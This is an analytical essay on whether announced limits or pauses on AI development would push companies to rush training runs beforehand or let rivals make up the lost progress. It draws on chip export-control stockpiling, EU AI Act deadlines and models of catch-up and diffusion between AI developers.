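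*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing companies that each choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause up to a fixed maximum. If a government announced a limit in this setting, a company already developing AI at the maximum speed could not speed up. Only a company that had been holding back could do so, for example one that had delayed a training run for safety reasons. Real companies have no fixed maximum, since they can borrow money and buy chips, but the leaders probably have less room to accelerate than their public statements about caution suggest.

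### Progress made early lasts

Burning oil sooner leaves less to burn later, which partly offsets the effect of a rush to extract it. But an AI capability that a developer reaches early still exists when the limit starts. If the limit holds AI at the level it has already reached, a rush beforehand raises that level for as long as the limit lasts.

Suppose a government announces a two-year freeze, and developers respond by making three extra months of progress before it begins. For the first three months of the freeze, the best models are more capable than they would have been without any limit. After that they are less capable, and when the freeze ends, they are 21 months behind where they would have been, instead of 24. The same rush before a six-month pause would cancel half its benefit. A short pause announced long in advance is therefore the riskiest combination.

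The loss is larger if the existing models are already dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the risk of disaster depends on how far the most capable model is ahead of safety, meaning the state of alignment research and of the institutions that deal with AI. A pause does not remove this risk immediately, because the existing model stays ahead until safety catches up. Suppose safety advances half as fast as capabilities do in a race. A rush that adds three months' worth of progress would then make the necessary pause six months longer. If the risk of disaster were 1% a month, those six months would add a risk of nearly 6%. If the existing models are safe, as most proposals for a cap on training assume, a rush does this kind of harm only if it produces a dangerous one.

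### What it would cost to hurry one training run

In one example, a company plans to spend $1 billion on a training run 12 months from now. Methods are improving, so the cost of training a model of given ability falls to a sixth each year. Training the same model six months earlier would cost √6 times as much, or about $2.45 billion, so hurrying would make financial sense only if it were worth at least the extra $1.45 billion or so to the company.

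Now the company learns that a limit may take effect just after month 6 and block the run. If the government enforces the limit, the company will lose $3 billion in revenue, net of the $1 billion it would save by not training. Hurrying costs an extra $1.45 billion, so it pays if

chance of enforcement × $3 billion > $1.45 billion,

which means a chance above about 48%. If the $3 billion did not already take account of the saved training cost, the net loss would be only $2 billion and the chance would have to exceed 72%.

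The result depends heavily on how far the company has to bring the run forward.

| Months brought forward | Cost of the run | Hurrying pays if the chance of enforcement is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.16 billion | 5% |
| 3 | $1.57 billion | 19% |
| 6 | $2.45 billion | 48% |
| 9 | $3.83 billion | 94% |
| 12 | $6 billion | Never pays |

A deadline would therefore mainly speed up runs that companies had planned for the few months after it. Runs planned for much later are too expensive to bring forward, because the company would miss too many improvements in methods. If methods improved only twofold a year, bringing the run forward by six months would cost an extra $0.41 billion and would be worthwhile if the chance of the limit taking effect were above 14%. Fast progress in methods discourages companies from rushing, but it also makes a cap on compute harder to maintain.

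Hurrying is more attractive for two other reasons. A model that is ready six months early can start earning money six months early. If this brought in an extra $500 million, the threshold would fall from 48% to 32%. (If it brought in more than $1.45 billion, the company would already have planned the earlier run, and the announcement would change nothing.) The limit could also raise the value of a model finished before it took effect. Frontier models normally lose their lead within months, but the best model at the start of a freeze would have no stronger competitor until the freeze ended. An extra $3 billion in revenue from this would, on its own, lower the threshold from 48% to 24%. This is a real danger of a freeze. It resembles a complaint that Fudenberg and Koh attribute to critics of pacing, that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

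Besides paying more, the company would have to find 2.45 times as much computing for the earlier run. If the company in Larsen and Dean's example used its whole research budget for one training run, it could not find that much even by dropping all its customers and using its idle chips. In practice, much of that budget goes to experiments, so the company could cancel some of them to make room. But it finds better methods through experiments, so it would be giving up later progress for one early model. It could instead spend the planned $1 billion at month 6 and accept a weaker model, equivalent to one that would cost about $410 million at month 12.

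Starting a single run early may also matter less than it seems. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, the first main stage of training a model, pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If the same reasoning works in reverse, starting one run six weeks early would bring dangerous capabilities forward by only a few days. An early start matters more under a strict cap, because a run that finishes just before the cap begins produces a model that would otherwise not exist until the cap ends.

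### Pausing at once or on a later date

In September 2026, people who took the idea of a pause seriously argued online about whether companies should stop at once or agree to stop later. Some who favoured stopping at once thought it simpler and more reliable than trying to pick exactly the right moment. Setting a later date also raised the same worry as the green paradox, that companies might speed up before the limit took effect. If they knew when the pause would start, they might take on debt, hire quickly and buy all the compute they could to get as far as possible before then.

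One reply was that companies are too divided to rush in this way. Many employees worry about the pace of AI, and anyone who kept advancing capabilities just before an agreed pause might lose the respect of colleagues and the public. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, an August 2026 review of the debate, gives some evidence of this pressure. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that it was not rational for anyone at a frontier company to do capabilities research. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to demand a pause, and promised Senate action if they refused.

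This reply seems only partly convincing. The same review quotes Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation, who wanted OpenAI to move most of its researchers to the alignment and control of self-improving AI. As far as Shavit knew, only about 20 of more than 1,000 were working on it. If staff concern has not changed what researchers do each day, it may not prevent a rush either, because much of a rush would look like ordinary work. Pressure from staff would also be weakest at the company whose staff worry least, and that company might set the level at which everyone else stops.

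Even an immediate pause needs a date, because companies cannot stop all their training at a moment's notice. If they agree only to stop as soon as possible, each has a reason to take its time, and the others cannot tell whether it is stalling or needs the time. A promise to stop within two weeks solves this problem by setting a date. The choice is therefore between short and long notice. Two weeks might be enough to finish a run that is nearly done, but not to build a data centre or plan and complete a new frontier run.

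A date also helps companies coordinate by giving them a definite time to stop. For example, one company could promise to pause by the end of the month if a named rival promised the same. Without a date, both could agree that a pause would be necessary someday but never decide that the time had come.

The case for waiting rests on other grounds. *ai pause the case for asap* lists several reasons that people give for it and disputes them:

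- More advanced AI would be more useful for safety research during the pause.
- The public may tolerate only a few months of pausing, so it is better to save them for when they matter most.
- If nothing terrible seems about to happen when companies pause, a backlash could make later safety measures harder.
- Today's models are not yet dangerous.

The AI Futures Project's researchers are confident that aggressive pacing would be good once AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about starting in August 2026, which some think would already have been clearly good and others expected to be neutral or weakly good. They warn that a government that plans to wait may change its mind, or may recognise the milestone only after AI has reached a more dangerous one. In December, Lifland wanted companies to pause AI research as soon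 as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious about a deal.

None of the reasons for waiting requires a government to announce a calendar date far in advance. IFP would tie its measures to a threshold for dangerous kinds of automated research. That removes the fixed deadline but gives developers a reason to hide how close they are to the threshold. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch companies that train their models to do badly on tests. Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes restraint harder in general, because the longer a company can hide new capabilities, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds.

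*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that nobody can time a pause precisely and proposes limits that governments can adjust, such as a cap that rises over time. Such a cap would also weaken the incentive to rush. If it delayed the run in the example by only a few months and cost the company $500 million, the company would lose money by spending an extra $1.45 billion to avoid the delay, even if enforcement were certain.

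An immediate pause can cause a different kind of rush. A ceiling at the leader's current level does not slow the companies below it, and it may encourage them to hurry if it gives them a chance to catch up. In 2023 an open letter asked companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The blog Planned Obsolescence pointed out that OpenAI might be the only company able to train such a model in that time. Others could use the six months to rush to GPT-4's level, and OpenAI might then respond with a larger run than it had planned. No company paused, so this was not tested.

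### Data centres that companies might not build

An expected limit can also work against a rush by discouraging investment, as Bogmans and colleagues found for oil and gas companies. The same could happen with data centres, which take years to pay for themselves.

Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion to build and earns $2.5 billion a year after running costs, until its chips become outdated after five years. It earns $12.5 billion in total, so it is worth building. If a limit on training halves its income after two years, it earns only $8.75 billion and loses money. Ignoring interest, it is worth building only if the chance of that limit is below two-thirds. If the limit would instead arrive after four years, the data centre would still earn $11.25 billion and be worth building, and its chips might allow some extra training before the deadline.

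A company could rush a training run and cancel a data centre at the same time, because the run pays off before the limit and the data centre mostly afterwards. The theory suggests the same pattern for oil, with production rising at first and falling later. With the numbers used here, a 70% chance of enforcement would be enough to make the company bring its run forward by six months and cancel the data centre. At 55%, it would hurry the run and still build the data centre, the worst outcome for a government that wants to slow AI down.

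A limit on AI training would probably discourage investment less than a limit on oil extraction. An oil platform has little other use, but a company that may not train models can use the same chips to run existing ones for customers. Its loss of income would depend on how much more those customers would buy. When Larsen and Dean move most of their example company's compute away from capabilities, the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. The company would have to sell 2.7 times as much computing, and if its rivals did the same, prices would probably fall. Demand for AI is growing fast, so customers might absorb the extra supply within a year or two. A limit on both training and using models would discourage investment much more.

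### Which effect is likely to be stronger?

The effect depends most on the length of notice. A few weeks is too short for most ways of speeding up training. With a year or two, a company can secure chips and rearrange its research plans. Much of the cost of existing data centres is already sunk, so the rush to train is likely to outweigh the fall in investment. With many years' notice, companies can build data centres and recover the cost before the limit starts, so investment falls mainly in the last few years, when a new data centre would no longer have time to pay for itself.

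Ordinary American rulemaking would give developers plenty of time to prepare for a limit, but also reason to doubt that it would ever take effect. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, a federal agency has to publish a draft rule, collect comments and answer them, which usually takes 12 to 24 months. Companies can then sue, and a single judge can suspend the rule.

A limit that nobody believes in causes neither a rush to train nor a fall in investment. According to Lawfare, no company paused after the 2023 letter because none could be confident that the others would follow. Expectations of a limit were stronger by late 2026. On September 12, the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*), but policymakers' reactions differed (White, *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*).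 In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expected governments to try some form of pacing in the near future, but thought that nobody knew what it would mean in practice.

Such a vague expectation gives companies little reason to hurry a run, since they don't know which runs a rule would block or when. It gives them more reason to buy chips, which would be useful under many rules. A firm date would strengthen both the rush to train and the fall in investment. As the table shows, a 19% chance of enforcement could be enough to bring forward a run due three months after the deadline, while the data centre in the example becomes unattractive only at 67%. A limit that companies doubt will be enforced may therefore do more to hurry training than to reduce investment, at least for runs that are nearly ready.

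Grandfathering, or exempting what already exists when a rule takes effect, gives companies more reason to hurry. The decision example assumes that the company can keep selling a model it finished before the limit. If the government required companies to withdraw models above the cap, the hurried model would earn nothing after month 6, and the company would have no reason to build it. Most proposals would still let companies keep using existing models, because people already rely on them. Exempting training runs already in progress would be even riskier, because a company could start a large run the day before the deadline and keep extending it. Exempting existing data centres would also encourage companies to build them early, even though the prospect of a limit would otherwise discourage construction.

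Companies that rush to train a new model also need money before it earns any, so rushing is easier for those that have large profits elsewhere or have just sold shares. Fudan University (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for a share sale, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, days before it called for a slowdown in June. Companies that depend on loans are in a weaker position because lenders can read the announcement too. If a limit is likely to cut future earnings, lenders will charge more for loans against those earnings or refuse them, and they will be most reluctant when the limit is most credible.

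Investors do not seem to have treated the first steps towards pacing as a threat. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on November 30, when the company announced its training delay and Amodei proposed a legal speed limit. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially for shares that had fallen below their initial sale price the week before. Investors may also have thought that an industry-wide limit would protect a company already near the front. If so, a credible limit might make it easier for the leaders to pay for a rush to train before it took effect, and harder for their smaller rivals to borrow.

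## Have companies hurried ahead of AI rules and chip controls so far?

Export controls on the equipment needed for AI training are the closest thing to an announced limit on that training. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan restrict which chips and chipmaking machines companies may sell to China. Chinese buyers often saw the restrictions coming and bought a great deal beforehand. It is harder to tell how much they bought because of the controls, and harder still to tell whether anyone trained a model sooner as a result.

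### Nvidia's chips

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, responded with weaker versions that the rules allowed. By August 2023 Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion worth. Data Center Dynamics' *China's tech giants order $5bn in Nvidia chips* (2023), which relied on a Financial Times report, attributed the orders to fear that Washington would ban the weaker chips too. According to Qian's *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says* (2023), Nvidia instead said that internet companies spend billions on data centres every year and often order many months ahead. Nvidia may have been right, because $4 billion of the chips were for delivery in 2024, too late to offer much protection against a ban that could come within weeks.

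The ban came in mid-October 2023, with 30 days' notice. Nvidia had already filled its Chinese orders for the year and tried to deliver some of the 2024 orders before the deadline, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* (Lim, 2023). Nvidia was hurrying to sell, much as an oil owner does in Sinn's argument. But on October 23 the US government told Nvidia that the controls on its data centre chips applied immediately, so it lost more than three weeks of possible shipments (*Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'*, Export Compliance Daily, 2023).

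Nvidia then designed an even weaker chip for China, the H20, and the same thing happened on a larger scale. According to KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*, a reprint of a Nikkei Asia report, the three companies began preparing for a ban in 2024. In early 2025 they asked Nvidia for about a million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May. The orders were worth more than $12 billion. On April 9 the US government told Nvidia, this time without notice, that H20 exports to China now needed a licence. Only several billion dollars' worth of the chips had shipped by then.

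Before the new requirement, Nvidia's H20 sales ran at perhaps 1.4 to 1.9 times their 2024 rate. Nvidia (2025) reported selling $4.6 billion of the chips in the roughly ten weeks of that quarter before the requirement. Analysts cited by Fortune (2025) put H20 sales for the whole of 2024 at around $12 billion, which is about $2.4 billion per ten weeks if spread evenly over the year. The chip was on sale for only part of 2024, though, so the normal ten-week figure may have been closer to $3.2 billion.

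Besides fearing a ban, companies needed chips to run models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which were cheap and capable and became very popular in early 2025. The Standard's *Chinese firms place US$16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips* attributes that quarter's surge in H20 orders to demand for these models.

Nvidia estimated that the ban would cost it about $8 billion in sales in the following quarter, more than the $7.1 billion it would otherwise have sold in the quarter when the ban arrived. This points to real growth in demand, because Nvidia should have expected weaker sales afterwards if customers had only been buying early. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the companies wanted their rush orders by the end of May, a month into the following quarter, so the $8 billion could include some early buying.

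The US government later allowed some sales to resume, but the buyers' fears proved broadly right. Nvidia assumed in its 2026 forecast that it would earn nothing from data centre computing in China.

### Memory for AI chips

The largest rush in a short time may have been for high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to an AI processor and supply it with data. Huawei, Baidu and several start-ups had been stockpiling it since early 2024 because they expected new restrictions, according to TechNode's *Huawei and Baidu stockpile Samsung HBM chips as US export restrictions loom* (2024). Sales to China made up about 30% of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of 2024.

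The US Bureau of Industry and Security announced the restrictions on December 2, 2024, and gave companies until December 31 to comply with most of them, according to its notice, *New BIS License Type C71* (2024). Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China in those four weeks, more than half of the 13 million that China obtained in total. By their figures, Huawei's 910C chip needs about eight stacks, so seven million would be enough for roughly 875,000 chips. They expected Huawei to ship 805,000 AI chips of all kinds in 2025.

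These figures are one firm's estimates, and the timing is a little unclear. Patel and colleagues also write that Samsung exported as much as it could over the whole quarter, so some of the seven million stacks may have left before the announcement. Samsung also had an unusual reason to sell to China, because it had failed to win the Western makers of AI chips as customers. That explains why it had so much spare memory, but not why shipments would jump just before a deadline.

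The rush seems to have weakened the control for about a year without defeating it. Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign memory by the end of 2025. They thought CXMT, the main Chinese producer, would make only about two million memory stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's chips. CXMT had stockpiled years' worth of machines in 2024 because it expected to be put on an American blacklist, which did not happen. Oil traders reacted similarly to the Waxman-Markey bill, which never became law.

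### Chipmaking machines

Chinese chipmakers had much more warning of the Dutch controls. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. In March 2023, the Netherlands announced that it would restrict exports of ASML's more advanced immersion machines, one step below its best. The government published the rules on June 30 and they took effect on September 1, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023). ASML still had licences to keep shipping until the end of the year (China Services Info, *ASML to ship advanced chip tools to China till year-end*, 2023), so buyers had more than nine months from the March announcement.

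Chinese buyers stocked up on Dutch lithography machines before the export cutoff. From January to July 2023, China imported $2.58 billion of them, already more than ASML had forecast for the whole year (Shen, 2023). In December, the last month before the cutoff, imports reached $1.1 billion, almost 1,000% more than a year earlier, according to *ASML's China sales surged despite secret Dutch deal with US*, a Bloomberg report carried by AJOT.

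ASML had other explanations for the strong year. It told investors that over the previous two years its Chinese customers had received far fewer machines than they ordered, so some of the 2023 deliveries were overdue. ASML (2023) also said in its annual report that customers elsewhere had postponed deliveries, partly because their factories were not ready, which freed machines for buyers it could not serve before. According to AJOT, the US and Dutch governments had secretly agreed that other markets would have priority, but ASML persuaded the Dutch government to license more sales to China because demand elsewhere was weak.

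These explanations account for the year's imports better than for December's. Overdue orders would have raised imports in any month, whereas a jump just before the cutoff looks like an effect of the deadline. But the December rush also depended on ASML having machines to sell. As with oil, a deadline speeds up deliveries much more when sellers have spare capacity.

Chinese companies' purchases of chipmaking equipment did not fall in 2024, as they should have if the companies had only moved their purchases forward. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, by the House Select Committee on the CCP, reports that China spent $38 billion with the five largest equipment makers that year, 66% more than in 2022. It also bought most of the immersion lithography machines that ASML sold in 2024. China still accounted for 33% of ASML's sales in 2025, according to Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue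 Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026), and ASML did not expect that share to fall to about 20% until 2026.

One reason is that China has been trying to build its own chip industry since at least 2015, with tens of billions of dollars in state funding, and would have bought many machines even without controls. Another is that each control may have led buyers to expect the next. Patel and colleagues say that Japan and the Netherlands often match new American controls six months late or not at all. In the meantime, Chinese companies can place rush orders for years' worth of equipment, and Japanese suppliers charge extra for quick delivery. Both reasons probably matter, but sales totals don't show how much each contributed. Most of the machines were not for AI chips. ASML's chief executive at the time, Peter Wennink, said that 90% of its business in China involved mature technology.

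| Product | Formal notice | Purchases before the control | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's weaker chips, 2023 | 30 days, cut short after about a week | $5 billion ordered by August | Routine orders for the next year |
| Dutch lithography machines, 2023 | More than nine months | $1.1 billion imported in December | Overdue orders, weak demand elsewhere |
| High-bandwidth memory, 2024 | Four weeks | About 7 million stacks shipped | Samsung's lack of Western customers |
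| Nvidia's H20, 2025 | None | About a year's supply requested, part of it shipped | Demand for DeepSeek's models |

Formal notice seems to have had little effect on when buyers placed their orders. They usually started months earlier, based on news reports and past experience, even for the H20, when there was no notice. But notice did affect how much they received. A government can therefore stop some deliveries by acting without warning, even if it cannot keep buyers from guessing what it will do.

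### Buying chips early and training models early

These cases show that companies will hurry to buy equipment, but not that they will hurry to train models. A company that fears losing its supply of chips has a reason to stockpile them so that it can keep training after the control begins, but no particular reason to finish a training run before then.

Export controls also don't affect chips a company has already bought. An H20 that ByteDance received in March 2025 was just as useful in May. A cap on training would restrict how a company uses even the chips it already owns, so companies would have less reason to stockpile them. Developers would probably buy fewer extra chips before a cap on training than companies bought before export controls, unless they expected to find other profitable uses for the chips or thought the cap would soon end.

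Purchases of the H20 are also weak evidence of a training rush because the chip is better suited to inference. According to KrASIA, it has about a tenth of the computing power of Nvidia's H100 for training and about a fifth for inference. Eugene Lee, an AI engineer in Hong Kong, told Nikkei Asia that the H20 was designed for inference and that many large models depended on H100s and H800s bought earlier. Most of the H20s that companies rushed to buy in 2025 therefore probably went to serving users.

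A training rush in China could also have gone unnoticed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled a large dataset of the machines that companies and governments use for AI, but it covers only 10–20% of China's total computing performance. Chinese owners have published less about their supercomputers since the United States began sanctioning some of them, and they have even more reason for secrecy if they use smuggled chips.

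### The EU's deadline for new models

The European Union's AI Act gave developers a reason to release models early. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes that the Act's duties for general-purpose models, such as documenting a model's training, began on August 2, 2025. But Article 111(3) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, gave developers two extra years, until August 2, 2027, to comply for models already on the European market before the duties began.

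This is a form of grandfathering, but it rewards early release more than early training. A company with a nearly finished model could release it a few weeks sooner by cutting back on testing. A company that had not started training when the deadline was close had little chance of meeting it.

The reward was also small for companies at the frontier. They replace their best models within months, so a model released in July 2025 would be long out of date by August 2027, and its successors would have to comply anyway. The exemption was worth more to a company that planned to sell the same model for years. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, five days after the cutoff, either because the model could not have been ready a week earlier or because the exemption was not worth the trouble. One launch is weak evidence about the industry. To find out whether releases bunched before the deadline,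 researchers would have to count new models on the European market week by week and compare the summer of 2025 with other periods.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and moved several of its dates. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that duties for many high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, now begin on December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. The amendments took effect days before the old deadline. A company that had hurried to sell a system before August 2026 gained nothing by it, and other companies may take the next deadline less seriously.

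The amended Act still gives companies some reasons to hurry:

- Generative AI systems already on the market before August 2, 2026 had four extra months to start marking their output as AI-generated, until December 2, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). New systems had to do so from the start.
- A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new duties begin can use the grace period for other units of the same type and model, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

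Four months is too short to justify much of a rush. The rule for high-risk systems gives companies a stronger reason to hurry, because one early sale can protect many later ones. Any rush it causes would come in late 2027, or in summer 2028 for systems built into products such as toys and lifts, which have a later deadline.

### What would show a rush to train

A rush to train would show up most clearly in the dates when companies start large training runs. Suppose a government announces in January that a cap will begin in July. If companies hurry, they should start more runs in the spring than they had planned, and fewer in the autumn than they would have under the cap alone. To detect this, researchers would need to know what each company had planned before January, because a company could later claim it had always intended a hurried run. They would also need to compare developers covered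 by the cap with those outside it, since a new chip or a better training method could lead everyone to start sooner.

Data on how companies divide their compute would also be useful evidence. If a company used a sharply higher share to improve capabilities after an announcement, and a smaller share to serve customers, it would be giving up revenue to train sooner. A company could also hurry without changing either share if it cancelled small experiments to make room for one large training run. Researchers would therefore need to separate large runs from other research.

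Chip orders are easier to observe but harder to interpret. An order placed after a cap is announced can help a company train before the cap takes effect only if the chips are running in time. Researchers would need delivery dates and a record of how the company used the chips. Otherwise they could mistake growing customer demand for a rush to train, as could easily happen with the H20.

The same problem makes it hard to judge how companies have responded to the pacing proposals since July 2026. Demand for AI was already growing quickly, so higher spending on chips that autumn would not by itself show that companies were trying to get ahead of a limit. Anthropic publicly delayed a training run rather than rushing, but that doesn't show what its competitors did. The outside evaluators whom Amodei wants in each frontier company could help if they recorded training plans and compute shares before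 governments set a date.

Local moratoria on data centres would be easier to study, because vote dates are public and permit applications usually are too. If developers hurry, applications should rise in a county in the weeks before its vote, but not in similar counties nearby. Filing an application costs far less than building a data centre, so researchers would also have to check how many projects went ahead. Even a clear rise in construction would be evidence only that companies had secured places to put chips, not that they had trained a model sooner.

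## If one AI developer or country slows down, do others make up the progress?

Economists measure oil leakage in barrels. AI progress has no such unit, so the natural measure is time:

leakage rate = 1 − (delay to the world's best models / delay to the restricted developer).

Suppose the leading developer stops for six months. A rival reaches its level after two months and then advances as fast as the leader would have. The leader is six months late, but the world's best models are only two months late, so leakage is 1 − 2/6 = 67%. If the rival needs four months, leakage is 33%. If it needs six months or more, leakage is zero, because the leader resumes before anyone passes it.

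Leakage from an AI pause depends on the length of the pause and on catch-up time, which is how long a follower needs to reach the leader's present level if the leader stops. A longer pause has a higher leakage rate, whereas a small oil producer faces the same rate whether it cuts a little or a lot.

| Length of pause | Leakage if a rival catches up in 2 months | In 4 months | In 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
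| 3 months | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 months | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 12 months | 83% | 67% | 0% |
| 24 months | 92% | 83% | 50% |

If a single American company stops, its competitors could plausibly catch up in two to four months, since Amodei says the country's frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If every American company stops, the AI Futures Project expects China to take roughly twelve months to catch up. As with oil, a limit leaks less when it covers more of the leading producers.

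The table assumes that the rival, once ahead, advances at the leader's old speed. Suppose instead that it draws level after two months and then moves only half as fast. When the leader resumes after a six-month pause, the rival is ahead by two months of the leader's progress, and the leader passes it four months later. From then on, the world's best models arrive the full six months later than they would have without the pause. Leakage from a slower rival is therefore temporary, although in this example the rival is ahead for eight months.

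### Customers, staff, money and chips

A developer whose training was limited could still sell its existing models, so it would lose customers gradually, as rivals released better or cheaper ones. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could already do many of the coding and other tasks that had brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the best closed model on a capability index, at 60% of the price.

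New customers speed up a rival's research only after a delay. Serving them takes chips that the rival could have used for training, so its research may slow down at first. Later, it can spend the revenue on more chips. A pause of a few months would probably shift little progress to rivals this way, but a pause of several years could shift a lot.

Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reviews a 2023 debate in which Nora Belrose warned that the least safety-conscious researchers would join companies in countries without a pause. They might not have to leave home, since they could work remotely. Belrose also expected governments outside the pause to encourage AI investment so they could get ahead. No country has paused, so nobody knows how many people or how much money would move.

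Staff and money produce little AI progress without chips, and manufacturers cannot quickly make more chips. A developer that paused and cancelled its chip orders would leave more for its rivals, much as a country that burns less oil makes oil cheaper for others. Most pacing proposals limit this effect by letting developers use their chips to serve customers, which gives them a reason to keep their orders.

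Chips seem to be China's tightest constraint. Testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It describes China's AI companies as rich in talent, data and cheap energy but short of chips and the money to buy them.

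Chinese companies have found ways around the export controls. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced American chips to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which the controls don't reach because they cover chip sales, not remote use. A company that can rent computing abroad can also escape a limit on data centres at home. An American slowdown would therefore leak much more if the government loosened chip controls at the same time.

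### Learning from the leader

When a leading AI developer slows down, its followers may slow down too, because they learn from its methods and model outputs. Oil is different, since Norway does not make drilling harder for other countries by leaving its own oil in the ground. AI methods and model outputs spread through published research, copying and theft, a process known as diffusion. In his November essay, Amodei conceded that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

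One form of copying is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this to American models, and OpenAI and Google have also condemned the practice. Followers can also use American models as research assistants, so a better American model speeds up their experiments.

Diffusion could in principle prevent leakage altogether, because a follower that learned everything from the leader would approach a paused leader's level but never pass it. If a follower six months behind learned nothing from the leader, it would continue at its own pace and catch up in about six months.

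Real followers are somewhere in between, and nobody measures where. The essay *America First* suggests measuring what share of each foreign release derives from the public capabilities of American models. If the share is large, an American slowdown might be nearly as effective as a global one, and much quicker to arrange. The essay presents this as speculation, and it seems right to treat it that way until someone collects the data.

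### How far behind are the followers?

Several estimates of the gap appeared in 2026:

- Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was 93 days behind the best closed models on December 3, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The lag is the time an open model took to reach a score that a closed model had already reached.
- Open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones in Mozilla's analysis, which used data from the nonprofit METR on how long a task AI can complete. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap at about four months.
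- American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones in May, according to Anthropic, which thought that tighter controls on chips and distillation could extend the lead to 12–24 months by 2028.
- The American lead over China was four to eight months in August, in the judgment of the AI Futures Project.

These figures are similar, but they measure different gaps. Not all open-weight models are Chinese, and Anthropic reports that Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models private, so China may be closer behind than the open models suggest. American companies also have unreleased models, so their lead could be longer than public comparisons show.

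The gap between open and closed models could also close quickly. In Mozilla's data, the length of tasks that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But so far, each new generation of closed models has reopened the gap.

A follower's lag shows how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. If the leader stopped, catching up might take longer than that, because the follower has been learning from the leader's continued progress. In another estimate based on judgment rather than measurement, the AI Futures Project says China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in America.

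### Gan's model of a follower

The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turned this reasoning into a model. In its simplest version, a follower advances in two ways:

follower's speed = own research + d × gap.

Here d is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month through diffusion. The wider the gap, the more the follower has to learn.

Suppose the leader is six months ahead, measured in months of the follower's normal progress. The follower closes about 13% of the gap each month through diffusion, which at first gives it 0.8 months of progress per month. Its own research adds the other 0.2. If the leader now stops, the gap shrinks to 3.5 months' worth of progress after three months, 1.9 after six and 0.7 after nine. The follower draws level only after 12 months, because its own slow research has to cover most of the last stretch. Gan's formula gives the same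 answer directly:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / d,

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops, about 3.9 in this example.

Gan's full model also lets research speed up as compute grows and as AI gets better at research. With a six-month initial lag, it implies that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Gan calculated this share, rather than measuring it, by finding how much diffusion would make the lag consistent with the 12-month catch-up time. Both figures are inputs taken from the AI Futures Project's judgments, so the model cannot be used to confirm that China would need a year. The share is also sensitive to the assumed lag. In the simple version of the model, with the same 12-month catch-up time, it is 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag.

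Gan also kept the six-month lag and varied how much the follower learns from the leader. Leakage from a year-long pause follows from the catch-up times:

| Diffusion's share of the follower's initial progress | Speed of own research relative to the leader's | Catch-up time | Leakage from a 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 months | 0% |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 months | 24% |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 months | 37% |
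| 0% | 71% | 6.0 months | 50% |

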